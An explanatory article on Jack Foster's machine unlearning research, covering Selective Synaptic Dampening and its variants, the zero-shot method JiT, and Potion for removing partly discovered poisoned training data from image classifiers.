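# Jack Foster's work on machine unlearning: Selective Synaptic Dampening and the methods that followed

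## Who Jack Foster is and what machine unlearning tries to do

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine learning model without retraining it from scratch. The demand for it comes largely from privacy law. A company can easily delete a person's photographs on request, but a neural network trained on them may have memorised some of their details, and nobody can trace afterwards which of its millions of weights each picture changed.

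Jack Foster is a machine learning researcher who began working on machine unlearning as a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the unwanted data than to the rest. The paper appeared in 2024 at AAAI, a large annual AI conference.

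### From farm robotics to unlearning

Foster studied computer science at Keele University and robotics at the University of Birmingham. In 2020 he joined AgriFoRwArdS, a British doctoral training centre for robotics in farming and food. The centre's profile of him, AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *Jack Foster*, is undated but has entries up to 2024. The plan for his PhD project there, a collaboration with Dyson Farming supervised by Alexandra Brintrup, was to spread sensors over small patches of a farm and have learning systems improve both from their own patch and from one another. The project was unrelated to unlearning. In October 2023 he also joined a scheme for visiting doctoral students at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He had earlier been a research assistant on nuclear robotics and on simulations of brain-imaging data, according to Cambridge's Institute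 for Manufacturing.

Foster said in *AgriFoRwArdS Cohort 2*, a late 2024 news feature from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, that he was leaning towards industrial research but remained open to academia or a start-up. He completed his studentship in January 2025 and was still working to submit his thesis, according to AgriFoRwArdS CDT's *AgriFoRwArdS Alumni*, whose latest entries date from September 2025. The department's undated profile, *Jack Foster*, lists him as a research student but may be out of date. His name is common, so the safest way to tell him from others who share it is the publication list in the training centre's profile.

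Foster did little of the unlearning work alone. Stefan Schoepf, also of Cambridge's engineering department, is equal first author of SSD, and ML Anthology's bibliography page *Foster, Jack* lists him first on Potion, the later method for removing poisoned data. Foster led the work on unlearning without access to the rest of the training data. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) sets out that work. Its second author, Kyle Fogarty, came through the same agricultural robotics programme as Foster; Agriforwards CDT-Cambridge (2022) listed him among its new PhD students.

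Foster's views have to be inferred from these papers and a few remarks on university pages. In the 2024 feature he said his main topic was "helping neural networks forget private and sensitive information without retraining them". The papers make a similar case, based on the right to be forgotten in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The SSD paper also lists harmful, manipulated and outdated information as worth removing, and the 2024 paper adds copyrighted material. Foster appears to have published no separate statement on AI risk.

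In the SSD paper, Foster and colleagues distinguish general information, such as the ability to detect the shape of a person, from specialised information, such as the ability to recognise Jane Smith. They say a model can keep general information after a deletion request without violating anyone's privacy, and they designed their method to protect it.

### Protecting weights and weakening them

Before unlearning, Foster worked on continual learning, which is nearly the reverse problem. A network that learns one task and then another tends to overwrite what it needs for the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning methods are meant to prevent it. Foster and Brintrup (2023) proposed one such method, an optimiser called BAdam, in *Towards Robust Continual Learning with Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization*. The preprint came out in September 2023, a month after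 SSD's, but Foster was giving talks on the method as early as May 2022.

BAdam stores two numbers for each weight, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses how uncertain the weight's value still is. Each training step moves the mean by this rule:

μ_new = μ_old − η · σ² · m / (√v + γ)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The σ² protects weights that earlier data have tightly constrained, because their σ is small and new data can hardly change them. Weights that no earlier task needed stay free to change.

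Foster and Brintrup tested BAdam on Split MNIST, in which a network is trained on the ten handwritten digits two at a time and must then tell all ten apart. BAdam scored 41%, while existing methods of the same family scored about 20%, roughly the score of a network that recognises only the last pair. BAdam scored 31% on the equivalent test with pictures of clothing, against 20% to 23% for the others. Foster and Brintrup saw clear room for improvement.

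The BAdam and SSD papers both cite elastic weight consolidation, an older continual-learning method. It estimates how important each weight is to earlier tasks from the Fisher information, which is computed from squared gradients of the loss, and then penalises changes to the important weights. SSD uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one number per weight, to find weights that are unusually important to the data to be forgotten, and weakens them. The SSD paper does not cite BAdam, so the idea that one project led to the other is an inference from their methods and dates. It is a natural inference, since someone who has spent a year or more studying which weights preserve old knowledge already has most of the tools for removing it.

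### The retrained model as the standard

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data completely and quickly. Foster uses a definition that divides the training data D into a forget set, D_f, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, D_r, which contains the rest. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch on D_r alone. Unlearning methods start with the model trained on all of D and aim to reach the same result with a fraction of the computation.

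Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and so two retrained models never have identical weights. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard version. Write A(D_r) for the random outcome of retraining and U for the random outcome of unlearning. Then for every set W of possible weight settings,

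Pr[A(D_r) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ W] + δ

and the same must hold with A(D_r) and U swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce any given kind of model equally often, and no inspection of the weights could tell which procedure someone had used. Larger values allow more of a difference. SSD comes with no guarantee of this sort, as its authors acknowledge, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments on how the edited model behaves.

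In the 2024 paper, Foster and colleagues break the goal into three aims: remove the influence of the forget set, preserve performance on the retain set, and limit the computation required. These aims conflict because the model uses the same weights for both sets of data. Retraining achieves the first two but requires too much computation. In the SSD experiments, retraining ResNet18, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 picture collection took half an hour. That is tolerable once, but impractical for a steady stream of deletion requests or a model many thousands of times larger. Retraining also requires the owner to keep the training data for as long as the model is in use, which is awkward when the purpose is to hold less of it.

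### Three tasks and one attack

The SSD experiments cover the three tasks researchers commonly use. In class unlearning, the forget set is everything with one label, such as all the rockets in CIFAR-100 or every photograph of one celebrity in a dataset of 105 celebrities. Subclass unlearning removes one kind of thing from within a broader label. CIFAR-20, for example, groups the hundred CIFAR-100 classes into twenty superclasses, and the model predicts only the superclass, so rockets are one of several kinds of vehicle. The last task removes randomly chosen examples, here 100 images from CIFAR-10, and most closely resembles unrelated individuals asking for deletion.

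The two measures of the outcome are accuracy on the forget set and a membership inference attack (MIA), a method of guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because models generally perform better on their training data than on new examples. The attacker fits a simple classifier (here a logistic regression) to distinguish the model's outputs on known training examples from its outputs on examples known to be outside the training data, then runs the classifier on the model's outputs for the forget set. The MIA score is the share of forget-set examples that the classifier labels as training data.

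What the two measures ought to read after a perfect removal depends heavily on the task. These are the figures that Foster and colleagues report for ResNet18 before any removal and after retraining without the forget set:

| Forget set | Accuracy on it, original model | Accuracy on it, retrained model | MIA score, original model | MIA score, retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 0% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
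| Rocket subclass, CIFAR-20 | 79.3% | 10.7% | 89.4% | 3.9% |
| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | 96.3% | 91.5% | 90.8% | 52.1% |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

Zero accuracy is the right target only in the top row, because a network whose training data had no "rocket" label would not learn to give that answer. The task is easier in CIFAR-20, where the labels are superclasses, and a network trained without rockets still places about one in nine of them among the vehicles. For sea images, the figure is over nine in ten, presumably because the other outdoor scenes in the same superclass look similar.

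The retrained model classifies 94.1% of the random images correctly, although none were in its training data, because it can learn from the thousands of other aeroplanes, frogs and trucks in CIFAR-10. The drop from 95.3% is smaller than the spread of about two percentage points that the paper reports for each figure.

The MIA scores for that task are somewhat suspect, because the attack labels 74.2% of the forget set as training data for a model that was trained without those images. A score means little unless it is compared with the retrained model's, so Foster and colleagues define good unlearning as matching that score. But the original model is within two points of the retrained one on both measures, so a method that did nothing would also score very well. The random-image test is therefore much better for detecting methods that do too much than methods that do too little.

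### Over-forgetting

Foster and colleagues also compared SSD with Amnesiac unlearning, which assigns random wrong labels to the forget set and trains the network further on them. On the 100 random images, it reduced accuracy to 59.0% and the MIA score to 25.2%. A retrained model would have classified 94.1% of those images correctly, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that Amnesiac unlearning removed them more thoroughly than the other methods did. The network still classified 90.2% of the retain set correctly, so its errors are now concentrated on the images it was meant to forget.

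This is over-forgetting, where the model does worse on the forget set than the retrained model would. It is a privacy problem because an outsider can notice it. The SSD paper takes this point from Chundawat and colleagues, who call it the Streisand effect and give the example of a model that recognises other aircraft but labels one Boeing a mushroom. No ordinary gap in training would produce that answer, so the mistake suggests that someone has tampered with how the model handles that image.

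Accuracy alone does not always reveal the problem. Bad Teacher, Chundawat and colleagues' method, trains the network to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set. It kept 90.0% accuracy on the random images, fairly close to the retrained model, but its MIA score was 49.3%, about 25 points too low.

How much removing an example should change a model depends on how much that example contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model classifies an example correctly when the example was in its training data, minus the same probability when it was left out. An ordinary picture scores near zero. A picture of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores high, because no model would answer "chair" without having trained on that picture. Foster and colleagues illustrate the same point with a data set of a million black cats and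 a million white dogs. Retraining without one of the black cats would leave the model practically unchanged, so unlearning that cat should too.

That conclusion holds for a deletion request, which concerns only the specific examples. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" and keep the word "unlearning" for removing everything the examples stand for, including what the model learned from similar examples outside the forget set. The standard of success is then a model trained without any example of the concept, so we can no longer justify leaving the network alone because it would have learned the same thing from other cats. The membership inference attack is also no longer a suitable test, because it might find no trace of the forget set in a model that can still do everything those examples illustrated.

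## How Selective Synaptic Dampening works and how well it forgets

SSD weakens the weights that are unusually important to the forget set. It does this in a single edit, with no further training afterwards.

### The algorithm

SSD measures importance with the diagonal Fisher information. For a dataset D and a weight θ_i, this is the squared gradient of the loss L, averaged over the examples in D:

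F_i(D) = (1/|D|) · Σ (∂L/∂θ_i)²

A large value means that small changes to the weight have a strong effect on the loss for those examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute F_i(D) for every weight on the full training set and store the results. The owner can then discard the data.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute F_i(D_f) on the forget set.
3. Select every weight for which F_i(D_f) > α · F_i(D).
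4. Multiply each selected weight by β = min(λ · F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1).

The setting α controls how specialised a weight must be before SSD changes it, and λ controls how much of the weight remains. The cap of 1 prevents a large λ from making weights grow.

Foster and colleagues compare the forget set with all the data so that the owner doesn't have to recompute the stored importances for every request. Comparing it with the retain set would be more natural, but they accept the full data as a substitute because the forget set is usually so small that the two calculations give nearly the same values.

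Foster and his co-authors explain the rule by starting from a cruder one, which sets every weight with any importance to the forget set to zero. This would remove the forget set but ruin the model, because most weights have some importance to almost any image and the retain set depends on many of the same ones. Adding the threshold α protects most of the shared weights, but zeroing still treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far above it. To keep the model working, α would have to be so high that few weights qualified, and the model would then forget very little. Dampening instead shrinks each selected weight according to how specialised it is to the forget set, with the most specialised weights shrunk the most.

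All the ResNet18 tests on CIFAR data used α = 10 and λ = 1. With these settings, suppose, for example, that a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 0.50 to the forget set and 0.02 overall. The ratio is 25, which is above 10, so SSD multiplies the weight by β = 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, reducing it to 0.032. A weight with importances of 0.09 and 0.03 has a ratio of only 3, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

With these settings, every selected weight has a ratio above 10, so β is below 0.1 and the weight loses more than 90% of its value. In general, β is below λ/α, so the settings for the face-recognition test (α = 50, λ = 0.1) remove more than 99.8%. This is nearly the same as setting the weight to zero, but the small remainder does seem to matter. In *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) varied λ while removing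 the CIFAR-100 rocket class. They found that the value of λ made little difference unless it was exactly zero, in which case accuracy dropped sharply.

### A ceiling on the importance ratio

The SSD paper does not mention it, but simple arithmetic limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose there are N training examples and n of them are in the forget set. The overall importance is an average over all N, and no squared gradient is negative, so the forget set's share alone gives

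F_i(D) ≥ (n/N) · F_i(D_f), and therefore F_i(D_f) / F_i(D) ≤ N/n.

A weight reaches this ceiling only if it has no importance to the retain set. One CIFAR-100 class is 500 of the 50,000 training images, so the ceiling is 100 and α = 10 is well below it. A CIFAR-20 superclass has 2,500 images and a ceiling of 20. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and a ceiling of 10, so α = 10 would select no weights and leave the model unchanged, which is why large forget sets need a small α.

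The ceiling is exact for the formula above but only approximate for the released code. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that the code averages the gradients within each batch of images before squaring them. Gradients with opposite signs then cancel out, which biases the importances and allows ratios above N/n.

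### Results on image classifiers

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two image classifiers, ResNet18 with 11 million weights and a Vision Transformer (ViT) with 85 million. In the table below, retain accuracy is accuracy on the data the model should keep, and the figures in brackets are for a retrained model.

| Forget set | Model | Retain accuracy, before → after SSD | Forget-set accuracy after SSD | MIA score after SSD |
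| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 76.3% → 74.5% | 0% (0%) | 2.2% (1.0%) |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | ViT | 88.9% → 88.9% | 0% (0%) | 1.8% (3.2%) |
| Baby class, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 76.4% → 44.1% | 0% (0%) | 5.4% (2.4%) |
| Lamp class, CIFAR-100 | ViT | 88.8% → 89.1% | 36.9% (0%) | 0.4% (2.3%) |
| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | ResNet18 | 82.4% → 81.7% | 75.4% (91.5%) | 21.8% (52.1%) |
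| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | ViT | 95.7% → 95.6% | 97.1% (95.1%) | 82.2% (66.0%) |
| Baby subclass, CIFAR-20 | ResNet18 | 82.5% → 79.3% | 8.9% (80.0%) | 1.4% (44.8%) |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 90.7% → 88.7% | 93.6% (94.1%) | 72.7% (74.2%) |

SSD performed best on the rocket class. On ResNet18, it changed only 1.7% of the weights, yet accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero and the MIA score fell from 93.4% to 2.2%. Accuracy on the retained data fell by less than two points and stayed above the retrained model's 72.8%.

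The main retraining-free method before SSD was Fisher Forgetting, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto introduced in 2020. It uses the same kind of importance estimate as SSD but adds random noise to the weights, with more noise for weights that matter more to the forget set. It alters the whole model, whereas SSD leaves most weights unchanged. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove the rocket class, retain accuracy fell to 1.2%, close to random guessing among a hundred classes. It also took about eight hours, compared with half an hour for retraining and two minutes for SSD.

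The two minutes include 111 seconds spent loading the model and calculating the test scores, so SSD itself took about nine seconds. Foster and colleagues report that storing the overall importances in advance saves 84% of SSD's own computing time.

### Where it fails

Forgetting the baby class caused the clearest damage to the rest of the model. With the standard α of 10, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 44%. Raising α to 20 brought it back to 73.0% and still removed the class completely, so the damage came from the choice of α. The model's owner could find the better value by checking accuracy on the remaining classes.

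The subclass failures are harder to notice. SSD forgot too much about sea images on ResNet18, with an MIA score 30 points below the retrained model's, but too little about them on ViT. It did worse on the baby subclass. A retrained ResNet18 still puts 80% of baby pictures in the right superclass, presumably because it has learned from other pictures of people, while the SSD model does so for 9%. Retain accuracy fell by only three points, so an owner who checked only that figure would see little wrong. Detecting the error requires a retrained model for comparison, and SSD is meant to make retraining unnecessary.

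SSD can also fail to remove a class completely. The ViT still classified 36.9% of lamp images correctly, and after SSD was used to remove the electrical-devices superclass from CIFAR-20, it still classified 53.5% of those images correctly. The MIA scores were below 2% in both cases, so anyone relying on the attack alone would have concluded that the removal had worked.

SSD, like every other method in the comparison, offers no guarantee. The SSD paper states two other limits. SSD needs suitable values of α and λ, although α between 5 and 50 and λ between 0.1 and 1 covered all the paper's experiments. It also has no repair step, so the model can handle only a finite number of deletion requests before its retain accuracy starts to fall.

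### Loss-Free SSD

The Fisher information comes from the loss, and calculating the loss requires the correct label for each example. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, removed that requirement. Their variant, Loss-Free SSD (LFSSD), measures how sensitive the model's output is to each weight:

Ω_i = (1/N) · Σ |∂ ‖f(x_k)‖² / ∂θ_i|

Here f(x_k) is the model's vector of outputs for example k, and ‖f(x_k)‖² is the sum of the squares of those outputs. The method computes Ω on the whole dataset and on the forget set, then selects and dampens weights exactly as SSD does, and takes about the same computing time. The authors suggest using it for a catalogue of copyrighted images that may or may not have been in the training data, since nobody would have their training labels.

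They also tested how much α matters by removing the rocket class from ResNet18 with λ fixed at 1:

| α | Retain accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | MIA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% | 29.4% |

Thresholds from 5 to 25 work well. At 1 the network is ruined, and at 50 it still recognises most rockets. The ratio ceiling applies to LFSSD too, because Ω is also an average of non-negative numbers. The ceiling for this class is 100, and evidently few of the weights that matter for rockets have a ratio of even 50.

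LFSSD did about as well as SSD overall and avoided some of its failures. For example, LFSSD made the ViT forget the lamp class completely, while SSD left it with 36.9% accuracy on that class.

### Adaptive SSD

The range of α that works moves from task to task. Schoepf and colleagues found that for SSD it ran from about 10 to 80 for the rocket class in CIFAR-100, but only from 5 to 25 for the rocket subclass in CIFAR-20, although the images are the same. Their variant, Adaptive SSD (ASSD), fixes λ at 1 and calculates α from the size of the forget set. It starts with a percentile:

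p = 100 − log(1 + 100 · |D_f| / |D|)

ASSD then sets α so that it dampens only the weights above the p-th percentile of relative importance. With a natural logarithm, a forget set with 1% of the data gives p = 99.3, so ASSD dampens the top 0.7% of weights. A forget set ten times as large raises that share only to 2.4%. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar examples share weights, so removing many of them together takes fewer changes than removing each one separately.

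The ratio in the printed equation for α appears to be inverted. The equation takes the percentile of overall importance divided by forget-set importance, but the selection rule compares α with forget-set importance divided by overall importance. As printed, α would depend on the weights that matter least to the forget set, and the number selected would have no fixed relation to p. Inverting the ratio makes the equation match the paper's explanation. Anyone implementing ASSD should check the direction in the public code, which Schoepf lists on his GitHub page, if-loops.

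Choosing weights by rank avoids the ratio-ceiling problem, because α falls automatically when all the ratios are low. It also fixed SSD's worst failures when removing whole classes. Retain accuracy after removing the baby class was 76.1% instead of 44%, and the ViT no longer recognised lamps or electrical devices at all.

The subclass results are less convincing. Schoepf and colleagues say ASSD unlearns sea images more strongly than SSD. On ResNet18, ASSD reduced accuracy on these images to 34.2%, compared with 75.4% for SSD and 91.5% for the retrained model. By the usual standard of matching the retrained model, ASSD over-forgets more than SSD. On the random CIFAR-10 images, ASSD left forget-set accuracy at 95.3%, the same as before the edit.

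The variant is meant for correcting data entry errors when nobody knows the right label. Schoepf and colleagues trained small networks to predict whether an online order would arrive early, on time or late, after deliberately mislabelling some of the training data. They used ASSD to remove the mislabelled orders, repeating this for 100 random sets of errors. With 2.5% of labels wrong, ASSD raised the largest network's accuracy on new orders from 86.2% to 87.1%, slightly above the 86.5% from retraining. Results worsened when more than 5% of labels were wrong, though less so for smaller networks. At 10%, the largest network's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.5%.

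### Independent tests

Other researchers have confirmed SSD's ability to remove a whole class from ResNet18 more thoroughly than its other results. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) found that SSD had the second-highest retain accuracy on this task, behind SCRUB, a method that trains the model further, and ran more than twice as fast as SCRUB. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) compared SSD and LFSSD with their own method, which weakens whole internal units of the network. They removed five classes from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100. SSD and LFSSD both reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero and kept average retain accuracy within about half a point of that achieved by retraining.

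Some evidence also supports the intuition behind SSD that later layers hold the most specialised weights. *FiCABU* (2025), which describes a processor for unlearning on small devices, found that the weights SSD selects are concentrated in the later layers of both ResNet18 and ViT.

SSD did much worse on a ViT that Muizz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Retain accuracy averaged 78.9% but fell to 9.6% when one class was the target, and SSD left another target class largely intact. The ratio ceiling may be part of the reason. Each CIFAR-10 class is a tenth of the data, so even the most specialised weights can be at most ten times as important to that class as to the full dataset.

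The opposite problem appears when the owner has only a few examples of the class to remove. Muizz and colleagues gave each method five images of a CIFAR-10 class and kept the settings that had worked for the whole class. The gaps from the retrained model in retain accuracy and forget-set accuracy added up to 90 points for SSD and 67 for LFSSD. With five images out of 50,000, the ceiling is 10,000, which allows far more weights to pass a threshold chosen for a ceiling of 10. Retuning SSD's α hardly helped, but the search covered only the range reported in the SSD paper, and the right value may be much higher. Muizz and colleagues did not test ASSD, which limits the share of weights it dampens and so might have avoided the collapse.

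They also made five removal requests in a row. The SSD paper had warned about damage to the retain set, but on CIFAR-20 SSD's retain accuracy was still 85.7% after the fifth request. By then SSD was failing to forget, with accuracy above 50% on the classes it should have removed. Their own method forgot more reliably on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, but they judged SSD the better choice for repeated requests on CIFAR-100.

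These experiments, like those in the SSD paper, mostly start from one trained model per dataset. Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 copies of ResNet18 on each dataset, differing only in their random starting points, and ran SSD on all of them. For whole-class removal, the average variance in retain accuracy corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for Bad Teacher, the method that imitates an incompetent model. Both the 44% result for the baby class and the good results might therefore have been quite different with another copy of the same network.

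Foster and colleagues call SSD deterministic and report no spread for most of its results. Lanyon and colleagues found that the released code is not quite deterministic, because shuffling the images into different batches changes the importances. Correcting this made LFSSD very stable when forgetting whole classes, with a standard deviation in retain accuracy of about 0.25 points. The corrected SSD still varied widely, and its forget-set accuracy became much less consistent, though Lanyon and colleagues had not retuned α for the corrected importances.

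*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists SSD among several methods that forget too little when the images to forget are chosen at random. The tests used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection.

Even the good whole-class results may be a poor measure of what the network still contains. Muizz and colleagues found that blocking the output for the unwanted class, without changing any internal weights, came as close to the retrained model's accuracy as any real unlearning method. They also fitted a linear classifier to the network's last internal layer after each method had run. It could still pick out the removed class almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A few steps of further training on a handful of the removed images restored much of the class, both after SSD and after their own method.

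## Unlearning when data are missing: JiT and Potion

SSD needs the full training set once, to calculate the overall importances. Some model owners no longer have it because storage was too expensive, their access to the data expired, or nobody thought about unlearning when they built the model. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) proposed Just in Time unlearning (JiT) for these cases in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning at Scale via Lipschitz Regularization*. JiT needs only the trained model and the forget set, a setting known as zero-shot unlearning.

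### How JiT works

JiT makes N noisy copies of each forget example x by adding random noise ξ to every pixel. It then trains the model to reduce this loss:

ℓ = (1/N) · Σ ‖f(x) − f(x + ξ_j)‖ / ‖ξ_j‖

Here f(x) is the model's vector of outputs, and each component of the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The loss ℓ is the average change in output per unit of noise. JiT treats the outputs for the noisy copies as fixed during the update, so the update pulls the output for x towards the model's existing outputs for those copies. Unlike SSD, JiT trains the model a little further, in one pass through the forget set, and doesn't dampen any weights.

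The paper's first title refers to Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant k satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y. The constant limits how fast the output can change anywhere. JiT tries to lower that rate only around the forget examples. The reasoning is that a memorised answer depends on the exact details of one picture, so noise should disturb it, while general knowledge should survive the noise. Flattening the model's response around the picture should then remove the first and keep most of the second.

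The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 has a new title and a different argument. Foster and colleagues start from information gain, which is how much a model learns from an example. The gain is very small if the model could have predicted the example from the rest of the data. They use the slope of the model's output around the example as a practical proxy for information gain, and arrive at the same kind of smoothing.

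A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a score x into a probability for one of two classes, illustrates this. The decision boundary is at x = 0. The slope is 0.235 at x = 0.5 and 0.0066 at x = 5, about 35 times smaller. JiT therefore flattens the curve a lot for an example near the boundary, which moves the boundary, but changes little for an example deep inside its class, such as one ordinary black cat among a million, because the curve is already nearly flat there.

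The link to information theory is a heuristic. Nobody has proved that reducing the slope removes the information the model gained from an example, and Foster and colleagues list a stronger theoretical connection as future work.

### How well JiT forgets

The tests use ViT and VGG11, an older image classifier. The figures in brackets are again for a retrained model.

| Forget set | Model | Retain accuracy, before → after JiT | Forget-set accuracy after JiT | MIA score after JiT |
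| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | ViT | 88.9% → 87.5% | 51.9% (0%) | 4.3% (3.2%) |
| Lamp class, CIFAR-100 | ViT | 88.8% → 88.4% | 93.9% (0%) | 49.9% (2.3%) |
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 66.3% → 66.2% | 14.2% (0%) | 2.9% (10.4%) |
| Rocket subclass, CIFAR-20 | ViT | 95.7% → 92.2% | 0% (22.3%) | 14.7% (3.4%) |
| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | ViT | 95.7% → 87.4% | 0% (95.1%) | 3.4% (66.0%) |
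| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | ViT | 98.9% → 98.0% | 98.0% (98.8%) | 78.8% (91.8%) |
| One celebrity, face dataset | VGG11 | 94.0% → 91.4% | 1.9% (0%) | 4.7% (2.6%) |

In the first row, JiT removes rockets almost as well as retraining would when judged by the membership inference attack, but the model still classifies more than half of them correctly. This is probably because the attack depends on the model's confidence, which tends to be very high on training data. JiT lowers that confidence for rockets, but "rocket" can remain the top answer at a much lower probability. Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation, since a small network's uncertainty about a removed class after JiT was close to that of a retrained network.

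So the attack can no longer pick out the rocket images as training data, but the model can still identify rockets. That might be enough for someone who wants to hide that their picture was in the training set, but not for an owner who has to remove the class.

JiT did worse on lamps, reducing accuracy only from 97.2% to 93.9%. It roughly halved the MIA score, from 95.6% to 49.9%, but a retrained model scores 2.3%. On subclasses, JiT can severely over-forget instead. A retrained model puts 95% of sea pictures in the right superclass, while the JiT model puts none of them there. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that JiT over-forgets on ViT subclasses and suggest gentler settings.

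JiT easily beat the two zero-shot methods that Chundawat and colleagues had introduced, both of which can only remove whole classes. One reduced the ViT's retain accuracy to 1%, and the other left it recognising 94% of rockets. Boundary Shrinking, which shifts the model's decision boundary, came closer. It removed the rocket class from the ViT completely and matched JiT's retain accuracy, but JiT ran more than five times faster. On a larger ViT with about 300 million weights, trained on the ImageNet picture collection, JiT cut forget-set accuracy from 100% to 10%, compared with 60% for Boundary Shrinking, but lowered retain accuracy by 2.4 points. The 2024 abstract described JiT as state of the art among zero-shot methods. The 2025 abstract calls it competitive with the state of the art, which describes these results more fairly.

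JiT's best result against SSD is in face recognition. After forgetting the first celebrity, JiT kept 91.4% retain accuracy and SSD kept 55.8%, even though SSD had access to the rest of the data. SSD's results for the five celebrities ranged from 0.8% to 86.0%. Each method used the same settings for all five people, so these results probably reflect the danger of a fixed α more than how well SSD could do with a suitable one.

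### Limits of JiT and later zero-shot methods

The need for tuning is probably the main practical obstacle to using JiT in the strict zero-shot setting. Foster and colleagues searched over the learning rate and the size of the noise with 250 trial runs for each type of task. For forgetting whole classes, they chose a learning rate of 0.0003 for VGG11 and 1.5 for the ViT, which is 5,000 times higher. They tuned on one class and reused the settings for the others, which is realistic, but someone with only the forget set could not check retain accuracy during such a search.

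Foster and colleagues also advise caution with models that use batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. JiT smooths the model's response to each image separately, so this dependence interferes with the smoothing. The researchers restrict their claims to classifiers and leave generative models to future work.

JiT also lacks any formal guarantee, as do all existing zero-shot methods, according to *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025). Other researchers have tried to replace the missing data. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) generates adversarial examples to stand in for the retain set, so that the model forgets less of what it should keep. Wang, Zhu and Chen's *Jellyfish* (2026) addresses federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data. They use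 "zero-shot" more strictly than Foster does, for cases where even the forget set is unavailable, and generate noise to replace it. They discuss JiT but do not include it among their nine baselines.

### Why retraining fails on partly discovered poison

Potion is designed for cases where the owner still has the training data but has found only some of the examples that need to be removed. This usually happens after a data poisoning attack, in which someone plants altered examples in the data that a developer collects. The altered images might all carry a small mark in one corner, called the poison trigger, and the label "green light". A model trained on them could then classify a stop sign as a green light whenever the mark appears.

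Goel and colleagues (2024) named this problem corrective machine unlearning. Retraining is no longer the standard of success, because the retain set still contains the undiscovered poison. Those images have the same mark and false label, so training on them teaches the model the trigger again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the task gets harder as the discovered share of the poison falls. Methods that train on the retain set to protect accuracy have the same weakness. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SCRUB and Bad Teacher did not have even limited success unless the owner had found at least 80% of the poison.

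SSD partly works because it never trains on the contaminated data. It uses that data to calculate each weight's overall importance, but the hidden poison is a small share of the data being averaged. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned and the owner has found 100. If the hidden 900 rely on the same weights, a weight used only for the trigger is still about 50 times as important to the known poison as to the full dataset. SSD can find that weight, and dampening it disables the trigger for the hidden images too.

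However, SSD reduced accuracy by 5.7 points on average and by as much as 20, even though Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of α and λ for each test. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to reduce that damage with a new importance measure, XLF, and a new way to choose α, called Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN) search.

### XLF and PTN search

XLF changes one detail of LFSSD, whose importances come from the squared size of the model's output. XLF drops the square:

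Ω_i = (1/N) · Σ |∂ ‖f(x_k)‖ / ∂θ_i|

The derivative of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of ‖f‖, so squaring makes examples with large outputs count more and spreads the importances out. The spread matters because SSD and its variants select weights by a ratio. If a poor estimate puts a weight's overall importance close to zero, the ratio becomes huge, and the method dampens a weight that the model may need. Schoepf and colleagues compared several powers of the norm on random outputs and found that the plain norm gave the fewest extreme values.

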